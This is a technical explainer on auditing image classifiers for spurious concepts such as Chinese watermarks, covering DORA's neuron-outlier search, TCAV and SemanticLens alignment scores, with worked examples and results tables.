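Real pictures can show what a neuron detects only if the dataset contains examples of it. Neuron 744 in the last convolutional layer of one version of CLIP responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no pictures related to the films, so the ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most are misleading about what it detects. CLIP's training pictures might have shown this, but its developer has not released them.

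DORA avoids this problem by generating pictures from the network itself. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the picture to increase a neuron's activation. Between steps, it shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly, so the result doesn't depend on a fragile pattern of pixels. For neuron 744, the generated pictures do suggest *Star Wars*. After generating a few pictures for each neuron, DORA calculates the distances as before.

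Bykov and colleagues say that synthetic pictures are generally harder to understand than real ones. Also, some neurons have high activations whatever the picture. With real data, the program can correct for this by rescaling each neuron's activations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without data, it has to use the raw values, which can make unrelated neurons look similar. For example, adding 10 to every activation of the unrelated neurons in the table changes their vectors to (14, 10) and (10, 14), and the distance falls from 0.71 to 0.16. In practice, the researchers found that real and synthetic pictures usually gave similar angles, especially when the real pictures were the most extreme ones from large blocks.

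They also tested whether the distances agree with human ideas of similarity. For eight ImageNet networks, they compared the distances between output neurons with distances between the class names, which came mostly from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The average correlation was 0.50 for the layer-wise distance with real pictures and 0.40 with synthetic ones. An ordinary distance based on the Pearson correlation over the whole dataset scored 0.43. Using synthetic pictures instead of data therefore lowers the agreement on average, but the results vary by network. The synthetic version scored 0.53 on one network and only 0.16 on another.

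However, perfect agreement would be undesirable, because an accurate measure of a flawed network should place "broom" and "safe" close together even though they are far apart in meaning.

### Local Outlier Factor

Once DORA has a distance for every pair of neurons, an outlier detector can rank them. Bykov and colleagues used *Local Outlier Factor* (LOF) on trained networks. It compares how isolated a neuron is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Roughly,

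$$\text{LOF} \approx \frac{\text{average distance from the neuron to its neighbours}}{\text{average distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours}}$$

The full definition adjusts very short distances to make the score more stable. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means the neuron is an outlier.

Suppose the neurons for dog breeds are about 0.1 apart and those for tools about 0.4 apart. A neuron 0.3 from its nearest neighbours, all of them dog neurons, scores about 3. A typical tool neuron scores about 1, although it is further from its neighbours. A simple limit on distance would flag the tool neurons and miss the unusual neuron near the dog neurons.

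The auditor chooses how many neighbours to count and what share of the neurons to flag. Bykov and colleagues generally flagged the top 1%. Flagging a fixed share means that some neurons are flagged even if nothing is wrong with the network, so false alarms can be a serious problem.

The result also depends on the number of neighbours LOF uses, which was 20 for ResNet18. If seven neurons detect watermarks, at least 14 of each one's neighbours are ordinary neurons further away, so the group can stand out. If 21 neurons detect watermarks and lie close together, each has 20 neighbours just like it and scores about 1. LOF can therefore miss a flaw that affects only 4% of a layer (21 of 512 neurons).

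### Digits among photographs

For a controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained a single ResNet18 on 200 classes of photographs from Tiny ImageNet and 10 classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. The network had one output neuron per class. They computed the distances between these 210 neurons and tested whether outlier detectors could pick out the 10 digit neurons.

They tried five detectors. Besides LOF, there was an angle-based detector, which checks whether a point has others on all sides. Feature bagging combines the results of detectors that each see only part of the data. An isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to separate a point from the rest, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the points. The researchers repeated each test 100 times because some detectors involve chance. These are the average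 AUROCs:

| Detector | Pearson | Real pictures, pairwise | Real pictures, layer-wise | Synthetic pictures, pairwise | Synthetic pictures, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LOF | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One-class SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
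| Mean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The pairwise distance with real pictures has the highest mean, 0.90, compared with 0.80 for Pearson distance. But the detector matters at least as much as the distance. With Pearson distances, LOF does little better than guessing, while the one-class SVM finds the digits perfectly. No detector is best in every case, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no labels for choosing one.

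The researchers combined LOF with the layer-wise synthetic distance for ResNet18 and the other ImageNet networks. That combination scored 0.87 here, although that distance has the lowest mean of the five in the table.

This test is also easier than a real audit. The digit classes are legitimate, so finding them is not the same as finding spurious concepts. The digits are white shapes on a black background and look nothing like the photographs. A watermark is overlaid on a photograph of something else, and the neurons that detect it are usually hidden among others whose concepts nobody knows in advance.

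### Watermark neurons in trained networks

Bykov and colleagues then applied DORA to widely used networks trained on ImageNet. In ResNet18, they examined the 512 neurons just before the output layer, using five synthetic pictures for each. They report five outliers but list six: neurons 7, 99, 154, 160, 162 and 393.

The synthetic pictures for neuron 154 contain shapes like Chinese characters. To check what the neuron detects, the researchers ran the watermark test they later used in *Mark My Words*. Each watermark was a string of seven random common Chinese characters, so the neuron could not be recognising a particular word. Its activation separated the watermarked pictures from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. The real training pictures that activated it most also had Chinese watermarks.

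The neurons nearest to 154 also detect watermarks. The researchers list six of them (81, 129, 282, 347, 439 and 489), none of which was among the original outliers. An auditor who inspected only the flagged neurons would have found just one of these watermark detectors.

When the researchers gave the network the synthetic pictures made for this group of neurons, it mostly predicted "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". Synthetic pictures made for those output neurons contained similar characters. This connects the hidden neurons to particular classes, but the synthetic pictures are too unlike photographs to show how much a watermark affects an ordinary prediction.

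The results for all four networks are as follows. The last column counts only the flagged neurons that the researchers identified as detecting lettering.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Share to flag | Neurons flagged | Detectors of lettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 1% | 6 | 1 (Chinese) |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 1% | 13 | 4 (Chinese) |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 1% | 10 | 1 (Chinese) |
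| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 3.5% | 35 | 2 (Chinese and Latin) |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.25% | 6 | 0 |

For the three ImageNet networks at 1%, 6 of the 29 flagged neurons detected lettering. The other 23 aren't necessarily false alarms, since some may detect rare but useful things and others may have flaws that are harder to recognise than Chinese characters in a synthetic picture. Someone still has to inspect about five flagged neurons for every watermark detector found, but that is far less work than inspecting a whole layer.

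Neuron 427 in DenseNet121, which detects Latin text, became an outlier only when the researchers raised the share of neurons to flag from 1% to 3.5%. Text is a reasonable cue for ImageNet classes such as "web site", but the same neuron is harder to justify in a network that reads chest X-rays.

Developers often make such a network by fine-tuning one trained on ImageNet, which means training it further on medical pictures. To test whether the text detectors would still work afterwards, Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of DenseNet121 on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. Neuron 427's AUROC for Latin text fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Neuron 768 also still detected Chinese text, and both neurons were still outliers.

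However, the AUROCs after fine-tuning come from watermarked ImageNet pictures, not X-rays. They show that the network can still detect text, but not whether it uses text to make a diagnosis.

A developer who already knows about the watermarks can leave out the neurons most sensitive to them, which is simpler than hoping that fine-tuning will remove the sensitivity. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues ranked the neurons just before the output of another network, DenseNet-161, by their sensitivity to Chinese watermarks. They then trained a new output layer for a different set of photographs without the highest-ranked neurons. Leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% greatly reduced the new classes' sensitivity to watermarks, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

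#### CLIP's outliers

CLIP was harder to audit because it was trained on a much larger and more varied collection of pictures than ImageNet. The strongest of its six outliers, neuron 1865, detects white pictures and backgrounds, while most neurons so late in the network respond to more complex things. A white background could be a spurious cue for products photographed in a studio, for example, but DORA does not test this. The other five outliers seemed to detect rare but natural concepts, and the researchers could not conclude that any of them was undesirable.

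They found more troubling neurons by examining a map of the whole layer by hand. Five neurons that respond to pornographic images formed their own cluster, and none was among the six outliers. A second cluster contains 14 neurons that respond to pictures associated with parts of Asia. An auditor might well want to know about both clusters, but an automatic search for isolated neurons missed them.

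### Grouping neurons by relevance

DORA compares what neurons respond to, which may differ from what the model uses. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues describe a variant that compares relevances instead. This variant needs real pictures. They usually all come from one class, because otherwise the clusters might just correspond to different classes.

The program computes each neuron's relevance for each picture, combining all positions into one number. Every neuron then has a list with one entry per picture, and the program takes the cosine distance, $1 - \cos$, between each pair of lists. Suppose there are four pictures of cartons, and the first two have watermarks:

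| Neuron | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Web address | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Folded flaps | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The neurons for Chinese characters and web addresses are only 0.04 apart, and each is at a distance of 1 from the neuron for flaps. The first two are close because the model uses them for the same predictions, which could help an auditor see that both belong to one flaw. DORA might place them far apart, since Chinese characters and web addresses look different.

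The cosine doesn't depend on how large the relevances are. If the neuron for Chinese characters had relevances of 0.03 and 0.04 instead of 3 and 4, its distances would be the same. A neuron that hardly affects the prediction can therefore be as much of an outlier as one that dominates it, so an auditor should check the size of the relevance before worrying about a flagged neuron.

The program then uses a technique such as UMAP to turn the distances into a two-dimensional map meant to keep similar neurons together. A person can look for isolated clusters on the map or use LOF to find them. On a ResNet50 trained to recognise melanoma, a form of skin cancer, the map had separate clusters for rulers and for a bluish tint. DORA also found the rulers, along with white hair.

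The same procedure works for concept directions. The program converts each picture's activations into values along the chosen directions and compares the directions as if they were neurons. This can help when no single neuron represents the concept.

Pahde and colleagues point out that the approach assumes redundancy: a network has more neurons than it needs, and several of them do similar jobs. A neuron for a normal concept then has close neighbours, and one without them is suspicious. If every neuron had a unique job, all of them would be isolated, so isolation wouldn't help identify the spurious ones. Even in a redundant network, an isolated neuron may have learned something valid that the model rarely needs.

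### Flaws that are not outliers

DORA shares PCX's difficulty with widespread flaws, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge. Their later survey of 20 ImageNet networks found that nearly all had output neurons sensitive to Chinese watermarks. GoogLeNet had as many as 285 such neurons among its 1,000 classes, so sensitivity to watermarks was hardly an exception in its output layer.

The hidden layers may still be worth searching, since a few neurons there can influence many classes. DORA found watermark detectors in the hidden layers of three models from the survey, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. But when Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to images from one class of an endoscopy dataset, the concept was so dominant that it did not clearly appear as an outlier among the neurons. They suggest using PCX to look for a prototype that relies on the timestamp. Artificially increased brightness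 in chest X-rays was also hard to see on the map of neurons, but SpRAy and PCX both revealed it.

DORA can also miss a neuron that a spurious feature suppresses, because it uses only the pictures that activate each neuron most. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues found output neurons that Chinese watermarks suppress. The pictures that most activate such a neuron would have no watermark and might look normal.

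DORA can also miss a concept when a neuron responds to several unrelated ones, because it averages over all of the neuron's pictures. For example, if a neuron detects both wheels and watermarks, its average response may be too similar to that of other wheel neurons for the watermark to be noticed.

### Later approaches

Neurons can also be compared by what their concept examples show, which makes the comparison less dependent on activations. Dreyer and colleagues did this for ResNet50 in their work on SemanticLens, using UMAP to map the neurons from the image-text vectors of their concept examples. The map has a clear outlier for Chinese text. This supports DORA's finding with a different measure of similarity, but the examples come from ImageNet, so they would not reveal a concept like *Star Wars*.

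Vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches, pose another problem for outlier searches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons, fewer than 25 in one network, consistently activates strongly at a few patches with abnormal values. These neurons determine where the abnormal values appear, and changing their activations can move those values to other patches. An outlier search could easily flag these neurons, but they reflect how the network works internally and don't necessarily represent a spurious concept.

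Much recent work studies the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead of neurons. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept, which would reduce the problem of neurons with several meanings.

Researchers have found spurious concepts among these features without using outlier detection. *BlueGlass* (2025) analysed Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects in pictures, by looking at the 64 strongest examples for each feature, and found one feature that responds to hands. The network sometimes reported a knife or a mobile phone in a hand when the object was missing or unclear, which suggests that it was using the hand as a shortcut.

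In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025) automated more of the work for several versions of CLIP. They measured how much each feature contributed to the output and how well its concept matched the expected meaning. This uncovered hundreds of surprising features, including some for lettering and dataset artifacts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the relations between concepts in a vision transformer and looks for concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with it. The examples include spurious concepts for "freight car" and "hummingbird".

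*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses outlier detection to find unusual pictures, as PCX does. None of these four studies searches for features unlike the other features.

Such a search may be hard because sparse autoencoders are meant to give each concept its own feature, which removes some of the redundancy that makes an isolated neuron suspicious. If features hardly ever respond to one another's pictures, their response vectors are almost perpendicular. Nearly every pair is then about 0.71 apart, so a feature for watermarks is no more isolated than one for wheels.

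## Comparing learned concepts with expected ones

An auditor can choose a concept, such as stripes or lettering, and test whether it affects the model's prediction of a class, instead of searching for outliers. The older methods test one concept at a time.

### Testing one named concept

The simplest of these tools is the *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio (2016) describe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays fixed. If a probe can separate pictures with a watermark from pictures without one, the layer contains information about watermarks.

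Being able to read a concept from a network's activations with a probe doesn't mean the network uses that concept. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a network for handwritten digits before training the network. Its weights were random, so it had learned nothing about digits, yet the probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% between earlier and later layers.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) also measures whether the concept affects the class score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, train a linear classifier on one layer's activations to separate pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, from random pictures. The concept direction $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

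Next, they take pictures of the class in question, such as zebras, and calculate how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for picture $x$ and $h$ is the part of the network that turns activations into the class score, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ contains one number per neuron, which is how much the class score changes for a small increase in that neuron's activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the direction for stripes is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so more stripes would raise the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with positive sensitivity.

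The score only counts signs, so it ignores the size of each effect. Three pictures with sensitivities of 0.01, 0.02 and −5 give a score of 0.67, although the only large effect is negative. Dreyer and colleagues add that sensitivity differs from contribution. For example, a carton classifier may be very sensitive to lettering on a picture that has none, even though lettering contributed nothing to its output for that picture.

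Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had a high score for "zebra". Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

The method can expose spurious concepts. Using only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to "apron".

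An experiment with captioned pictures tested the TCAV scores. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom, and the networks differed in how often the word matched the picture. Testing them on pictures without captions showed what each had learned to use. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture itself, while for cucumbers some relied on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. When 50 people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks instead, they picked the more important cue only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

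#### What does the direction stand for?

A significant TCAV score does not show that the direction represents the concept it is named after. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows that a direction may also represent something else. If the direction for "striped" partly encodes "red", for example, the TCAV score for stripes includes the effect of the colour.

A direction's meaning can depend substantially on the comparison pictures. Suppose an auditor collects examples of watermarks, and most happen to be on cartons. If the comparison pictures are random photographs, the classifier can separate the two sets by detecting cardboard. If they are cartons without watermarks, it has to use the watermark's lettering.

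If every example has stripes on the left, the direction may also encode their position, and so stand for "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues also found that directions for the same concept in different layers don't have equivalent effects on the model, so a result from one layer may not hold in another. They recommend testing several layers, comparing related concepts with one another and plotting where in the picture a direction responds.

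These precautions help only with concepts that someone has thought of. A TCAV score for stripes, for example, would not reveal that a classifier also relies on a fence. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models that verifiably relied on planted artifacts. They tried three types of explanation, including concept activation, and all were ineffective when the user didn't know what the artifact was. The problem was worst for artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. To test for blur with TCAV, an auditor would first have to suspect it and collect blurred pictures.

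### How SemanticLens scores a neuron

SemanticLens reverses the order by starting with the neurons and searching for a phrase that matches each one. Any neuron without a match is left for a person to examine. Dreyer and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in January 2025. According to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the research institute where they developed it, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article that August. The figures below come from the preprint and may differ from those in the journal.

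For each of a neuron's roughly 30 concept examples, the program computes a heatmap for that neuron alone and crops the image to the area where the heatmap exceeds 1% of its highest value.

The average of the cropped pictures' vectors in an image-text model, $\mathcal{F}$, then represents the neuron:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of concept examples for neuron $k$. Averaging their vectors emphasizes what the examples share. Suppose each example's vector is the sum of a part shared by all examples and an equally long background part, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to all other backgrounds. The cosine similarity to the shared part is 0.71 for a single example and 0.98 for the average of 30, because averaging shrinks the backgrounds but leaves the shared part unchanged.

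The auditor writes two lists for the class, one of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. The program usually puts each concept into a template, such as "an image of palm tree", and the image-text model turns each phrase into a vector too. The program also computes a vector for the template with the concept left blank. This *empty prompt* is the baseline that accounts for the similarity a neuron would have to almost any phrase.

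With $s$ for cosine similarity and $\vartheta_\varnothing$ for the empty prompt, the two *alignment scores* of neuron $k$ are

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v\,\in\,\text{valid}}\ s(v,\vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_\varnothing,\vartheta_k), \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{u\,\in\,\text{spurious}}\ s(u,\vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_\varnothing,\vartheta_k)$$

Because each score uses the maximum similarity, only the best match on each list counts. For example, a hypothetical neuron in a classifier that recognises oxen might best match "curved horns" on the valid list, with a similarity of 0.24, and "palm tree" on the spurious list, with 0.31. If its similarity to the empty prompt is 0.20, its valid score is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 and its spurious score is 0.31 − 0.20 = 0.11.

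The neuron is closer to "palm tree" by 0.07. This difference doesn't depend on the baseline, because the same number is subtracted from both similarities, but the baseline determines whether each score is above zero. If the similarity to the empty prompt were 0.25, the scores would be −0.01 and 0.06, and the neuron would no longer match the valid list.

Finally, the program measures each neuron's relevance to the class, which Dreyer and colleagues take as the neuron's highest relevance in any test picture of that class. In their plots, each neuron is a dot whose position shows the two scores and whose size shows the relevance. They leave out neurons whose relevance is below a minimum.

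### Valid, spurious, both or neither

The signs of the two scores sort the relevant neurons into groups. The neurons in this table are invented, and the second is the one from the calculation above:

| Concept examples show | Valid score | Spurious score | Highest relevance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horned heads | 0.09 | −0.02 | 20% | Valid |
| Palm trees, some with cattle | 0.04 | 0.11 | 9% | Both |
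| Cart wheels | −0.01 | 0.08 | 12% | Spurious |
| Ropes | −0.03 | −0.01 | 6% | Neither |
| Sky | −0.05 | 0.07 | 1% | Left out, too little relevance |

Ideally, every relevant neuron would be in the valid group. Dreyer and colleagues treat any positive spurious score as a sign of a possible problem, so they would flag the palm trees as well as the cart wheels.

A neuron may match both lists because it responds to two different things, or to one thing that usually appears with another, such as cattle under palm trees. The phrases may also be too broad. The valid list that Dreyer and colleagues used for oxen includes "legs", which could also match a farmer's legs.

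The main advantage over TCAV is that the program can find unexpected concepts, the ones on neither list. If a classifier uses ropes to predict "ox", the program can report that it uses something the auditor didn't list, but can't determine whether that is a good reason for the prediction. A person then looks at the examples and adds the concept to one of the lists.

The comparison can also reveal missing valid concepts. In the network that Dreyer and colleagues audited, no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, which suggests that more training pictures of these breeds could help.

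### The "ox" audit

The network was ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet-50 with a longer training run. Dreyer and colleagues began by labelling the neurons relevant to "ox" with more than 50 phrases, which covered body parts, colours, breeds, landscapes and farm work. The neurons that matched none of these phrases included neuron 179, which responds to Indian people, neuron 1569 (palm trees) and neuron 800 (watermarks). (The preprint also describes neuron 179 in the same layer as a detector of long fur, so either one of the numbers is a misprint or the neuron responds to both.)

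Each of these neurons was also highly relevant to other classes: the neuron for Indian people to "butcher shop", "scale" and "ricksha"; the neuron for palm trees to "thatch", "bell cote" and "swimming trunks"; and the neuron for watermarks to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". An auditor who identifies one unexpected concept therefore gets a list of other classes to check.

For the audit, Dreyer and colleagues used 16 valid concepts and 19 spurious ones. They already knew about the Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, and put all three on the spurious list, along with carts, wheels, mud, grassland and sky. They examined the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the output and kept those whose relevance to "ox" reached at least 2.8% in at least one test picture.

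Some of the remaining neurons matched valid concepts, such as curved horns and short, rough fur. Others matched "Indian person", "palm tree", "cart" and "copyright watermark". These flags confirm what the researchers had already seen in the leftover neurons. That earlier discovery depended on a person recognising what the pictures had in common.

Researchers can use the same lists to compare models. Dreyer and colleagues audited VGG-16 as well as ResNet50v2 and found that both seemed to rely on carts and savanna, but only ResNet50v2 had relevant neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks.

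That difference should be interpreted with some caution because VGG-16 spreads its relevance over more neurons. Its most relevant neuron reached 8.0%, compared with 60.8% for ResNet50v2. If VGG-16 had five neurons for palm trees at 2% each, the cut-off of 2.8% would remove all of them, even though their combined relevance of 10% would exceed that of the network's most relevant neuron. However, a follow-up test with generated pictures also indicated that ResNet50v2 reacts more strongly to palm trees.

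If a neuron is scored by its highest relevance in any picture, it can look important because of a single odd photograph among the 50 test pictures ImageNet has per class. An average would show how much the neuron usually matters, but it could hide a concept that determines a few predictions.

### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison for 26 other ImageNet classes, from "red fox" and "zebra" to "screwdriver" and "sports car". This time they wrote only lists of valid concepts, with about 15 phrases per class. Every class had at least one relevant neuron that didn't match its list. ResNet50v2 used snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum".

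A single unmatched neuron is enough for a class to fail, so a result of 26 failures out of 26 is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a classifier classified images only for good reasons, each class had ten relevant neurons, and each neuron had an 80% chance of matching some phrase on a short list. All ten would match in only about 11% of classes, so about 23 of the 26 would fail.

Some of the phrases also describe things that are hard to see in a photograph, such as "Cold glass touch" for "beer glass" and "Delicate string tension" for "harp". They take up space on the list and are unlikely to match a neuron. The list for "snorkel" describes the tube, mouthpiece and straps in detail but doesn't mention water or a swimmer, so a neuron for either could easily count as unaligned.

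The individual findings are more informative than the total. A longer list of valid concepts might well have covered some of the unmatched neurons, but hardly anyone would add a person's skin colour to the list for a steel drum. Dreyer and colleagues are concerned that the network uses a neuron for people with dark skin to recognise the instrument, which may point to a fairness problem. They see nothing wrong in principle with the neuron itself, since it may help to recognise people of different appearance.

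### Who decides what is valid?

SemanticLens collects examples and computes vectors automatically, so Fraunhofer HHI's description of it as working without human intervention is fair for those steps. The result of an audit also depends on the people who write the two lists of concepts and inspect the neurons that match neither list.

If the auditor in the invented example adds "rope" to the valid list, because farmers lead oxen by a rope, the neuron for ropes counts as a good reason to predict "ox". If the auditor adds it to the spurious list instead, the neuron counts as a flaw, even though the network hasn't changed.

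The published lists contain several judgements of this kind. "Running through snow" is a valid concept for "red fox", but snow counts as spurious or background for "shovel". The list for "pier" includes "Open water view", while water is on the spurious list for "ox". These choices are defensible because a pier is hard to imagine without water. But a classifier that relies on water to recognise piers could fail on a pier at low tide, just as one that relies on snow could fail on a shovel in a garden.

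Researchers also disagree about whether it is spurious for a classifier to use objects that usually accompany the labelled one. Kim and colleagues found that the Siberian husky concept was important for "dogsled" and considered this consistent with common sense, whereas Dreyer and colleagues listed "cart" as a spurious concept for "ox".

The cart is arguably a better clue than it looks, because "ox" usually refers to cattle kept for work, and a cart or plough may distinguish an ox from other cattle. The phrases Dreyer and colleagues used to label neurons for this class include "Plowing" and "Pulling carts". They used those phrases to describe what the network had learned, before deciding what it should use.

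Whether the cart is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for. Associating oxen with carts may help a model find scenes of traditional farming in a photo library. In a system that counts animals in a field, the same association could make the model miss oxen that aren't pulling carts and report an ox wherever a farmer has left a cart. The auditor therefore needs to know the intended use before writing the lists, and may need different lists for two products that share a model.

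In some fields, experts already have written rules for what counts as evidence, though no such rules exist for classes like oxen or screwdrivers. To audit a melanoma classifier, Dreyer and colleagues took most of their concepts from a rule that dermatologists use.

### Wording, threshold and image-text model

Even when people agree on what is valid, the choice of words can change a neuron's group, because a list can cover a topic in general terms and still miss the neuron. The first phrases for "ox" included "Branches", "Savannahs", "Plowing" and "Hinduism", but the neurons for palm trees and Indian people did not match any of them well enough. Both matched once the lists contained "palm tree" and "indian person".

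Longer lists produce more accidental matches. Each score uses the best match, so adding a phrase can raise a neuron's score but never lower it. If each irrelevant phrase independently has a 5% chance of scoring above the empty prompt by accident, a neuron that matches nothing has a 56% chance of getting a positive score from a list of 16 phrases and a 62% chance from a list of 19. An auditor who adds many background objects to the spurious list will therefore get more flags by chance.

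A higher threshold reduces such accidental matches, but there is no standard value. Dreyer and colleagues use zero in their definition of the audit, 0.01 when they label the neurons for "ox", and 0.025 when they count the neurons in categories such as animals and textures. If a neuron's best match is a concept on the spurious list, with a score of 0.02, the neuron would be flagged under the first two thresholds but counted as unexpected under the third, because it would have no label.

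The number of templates also varies, with three in the labelling step for "ox", two in the audit and four by default. Dreyer and colleagues measured how much templates and image-text models affect label quality. For each possible label, they generated 40 pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text, and recorded the neuron's average activation. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than those for any other label, and 0 if they activate it least.

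These are averages over five networks and three sets of labels, using the best pooling method for the default model. "In a template" means the program put "photograph of a" before the concept.

| Image-text model | Concept alone | In a template |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP from OpenAI | 0.454 | 0.518 |
| CLIP trained on LAION data | 0.435 | 0.491 |
| MobileCLIP | 0.497 | 0.542 |

For comparison, random labels scored between about 0.06 and 0.25, depending on the network and the set of labels. Using a template that added three words to each concept improved the score by roughly as much as switching from the worst image-text model to the best. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.04, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the template helped with every model.

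The table measures labels, and a different label doesn't always change the outcome of an audit. For the class "ox", a neuron relabelled from "palm tree" to "tree" stays on the spurious list, but one relabelled from "cart" to "legs" moves to the valid list and is no longer flagged.

The number of concept examples can matter too, depending on the network. For the ResNet models, labels improved up to about 20 examples and then levelled off. For the VGG models, more examples made the labels worse under some settings. Dreyer and colleagues suspect this is because VGG neurons are harder to interpret. A VGG neuron's additional examples may show something different from its first few, which makes the average vector less specific. VGG-16's neurons also aligned less with valid concepts, partly because many respond to several concepts and others to abstract ones such as a silvery texture. An auditor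 of such a network has more leftover neurons to inspect, and they are harder to interpret.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the audit also inherits the weaknesses of the image-text model. A model with little training on a specialised kind of picture may place its concepts badly, and some fields have no suitable model. The image-text model may also have learned spurious correlations. If it associates carts with oxen, it could place pictures of carts close to the phrases on the valid list, and the audit might then treat a neuron for carts as a valid reason to predict "ox".

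## How far concept labels can be trusted

An alignment audit sorts neurons by what they seem to respond to, so a wrong label can put a neuron on the wrong list. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) compare several programs that label neurons and explain that such programs differ mainly in how they determine what each picture shows.

Network Dissection labels neurons using pictures in which people have outlined the objects, parts and textures. It finds the areas where a neuron is highly active and measures how well they overlap with the outlines for each concept. INVERT needs only labels for whole pictures. It picks the label whose pictures the neuron's activation best separates from the rest. CLIP-Dissect needs no human labels, because it uses an image-text model to rate how well each picture matches each phrase. It then picks the phrase whose ratings best follow the neuron's activations.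 SemanticLens also uses an image-text model, but applies it only to each neuron's concept examples.

### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Such neurons are a problem for SemanticLens because it averages the vectors of a neuron's examples. Suppose 24 of a neuron's 30 examples show wheels and 6 show watermarks, and the vectors for the two concepts are perpendicular. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the wheels and 0.24 to the watermarks, so the neuron's label will be "wheel".

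Dreyer and colleagues propose two measures that can warn an auditor about such neurons. *Clarity* is the average similarity between pairs of concept examples. With $v_i$ for the image-text vector of example $i$, $n$ for the number of examples and $s$ for cosine similarity,

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} s(v_i, v_j)$$

For *polysemanticity*, a clustering program divides the examples into two groups and adds up the vectors in each. If the sums are $V_1$ and $V_2$,

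$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - s(V_1, V_2)$$

Suppose a neuron has 15 identical examples of wheels and 15 identical examples of watermarks, giving it a clarity of 0.48 and a polysemanticity of 1. Another neuron has 30 examples of one vague theme, and every pair has a similarity of 0.48. Its clarity is also 0.48, but its polysemanticity is only 0.07 if the examples are split into two equal groups. Low clarity shows that a neuron is hard to label, and polysemanticity helps explain why.

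To test whether people see the same things in the examples, Dreyer and colleagues recruited over 218 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Some participants had to pick the odd one out of three groups of pictures, two of which came from the same neuron. Others rated how easy a group was to understand, or said how many themes they saw in it. The correlations between the computed measures and people's answers were above 0.74.

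Participants found the odd one out 85.6% of the time, while a program that compared the groups' vectors was right more than 97% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues suspect people could do better, because crowd workers often hurry to earn more. They also discarded 88 of 306 sets of results, mostly because the participants did poorly on questions with known answers. The correlations therefore describe the more careful participants and might be lower if all participants were included.

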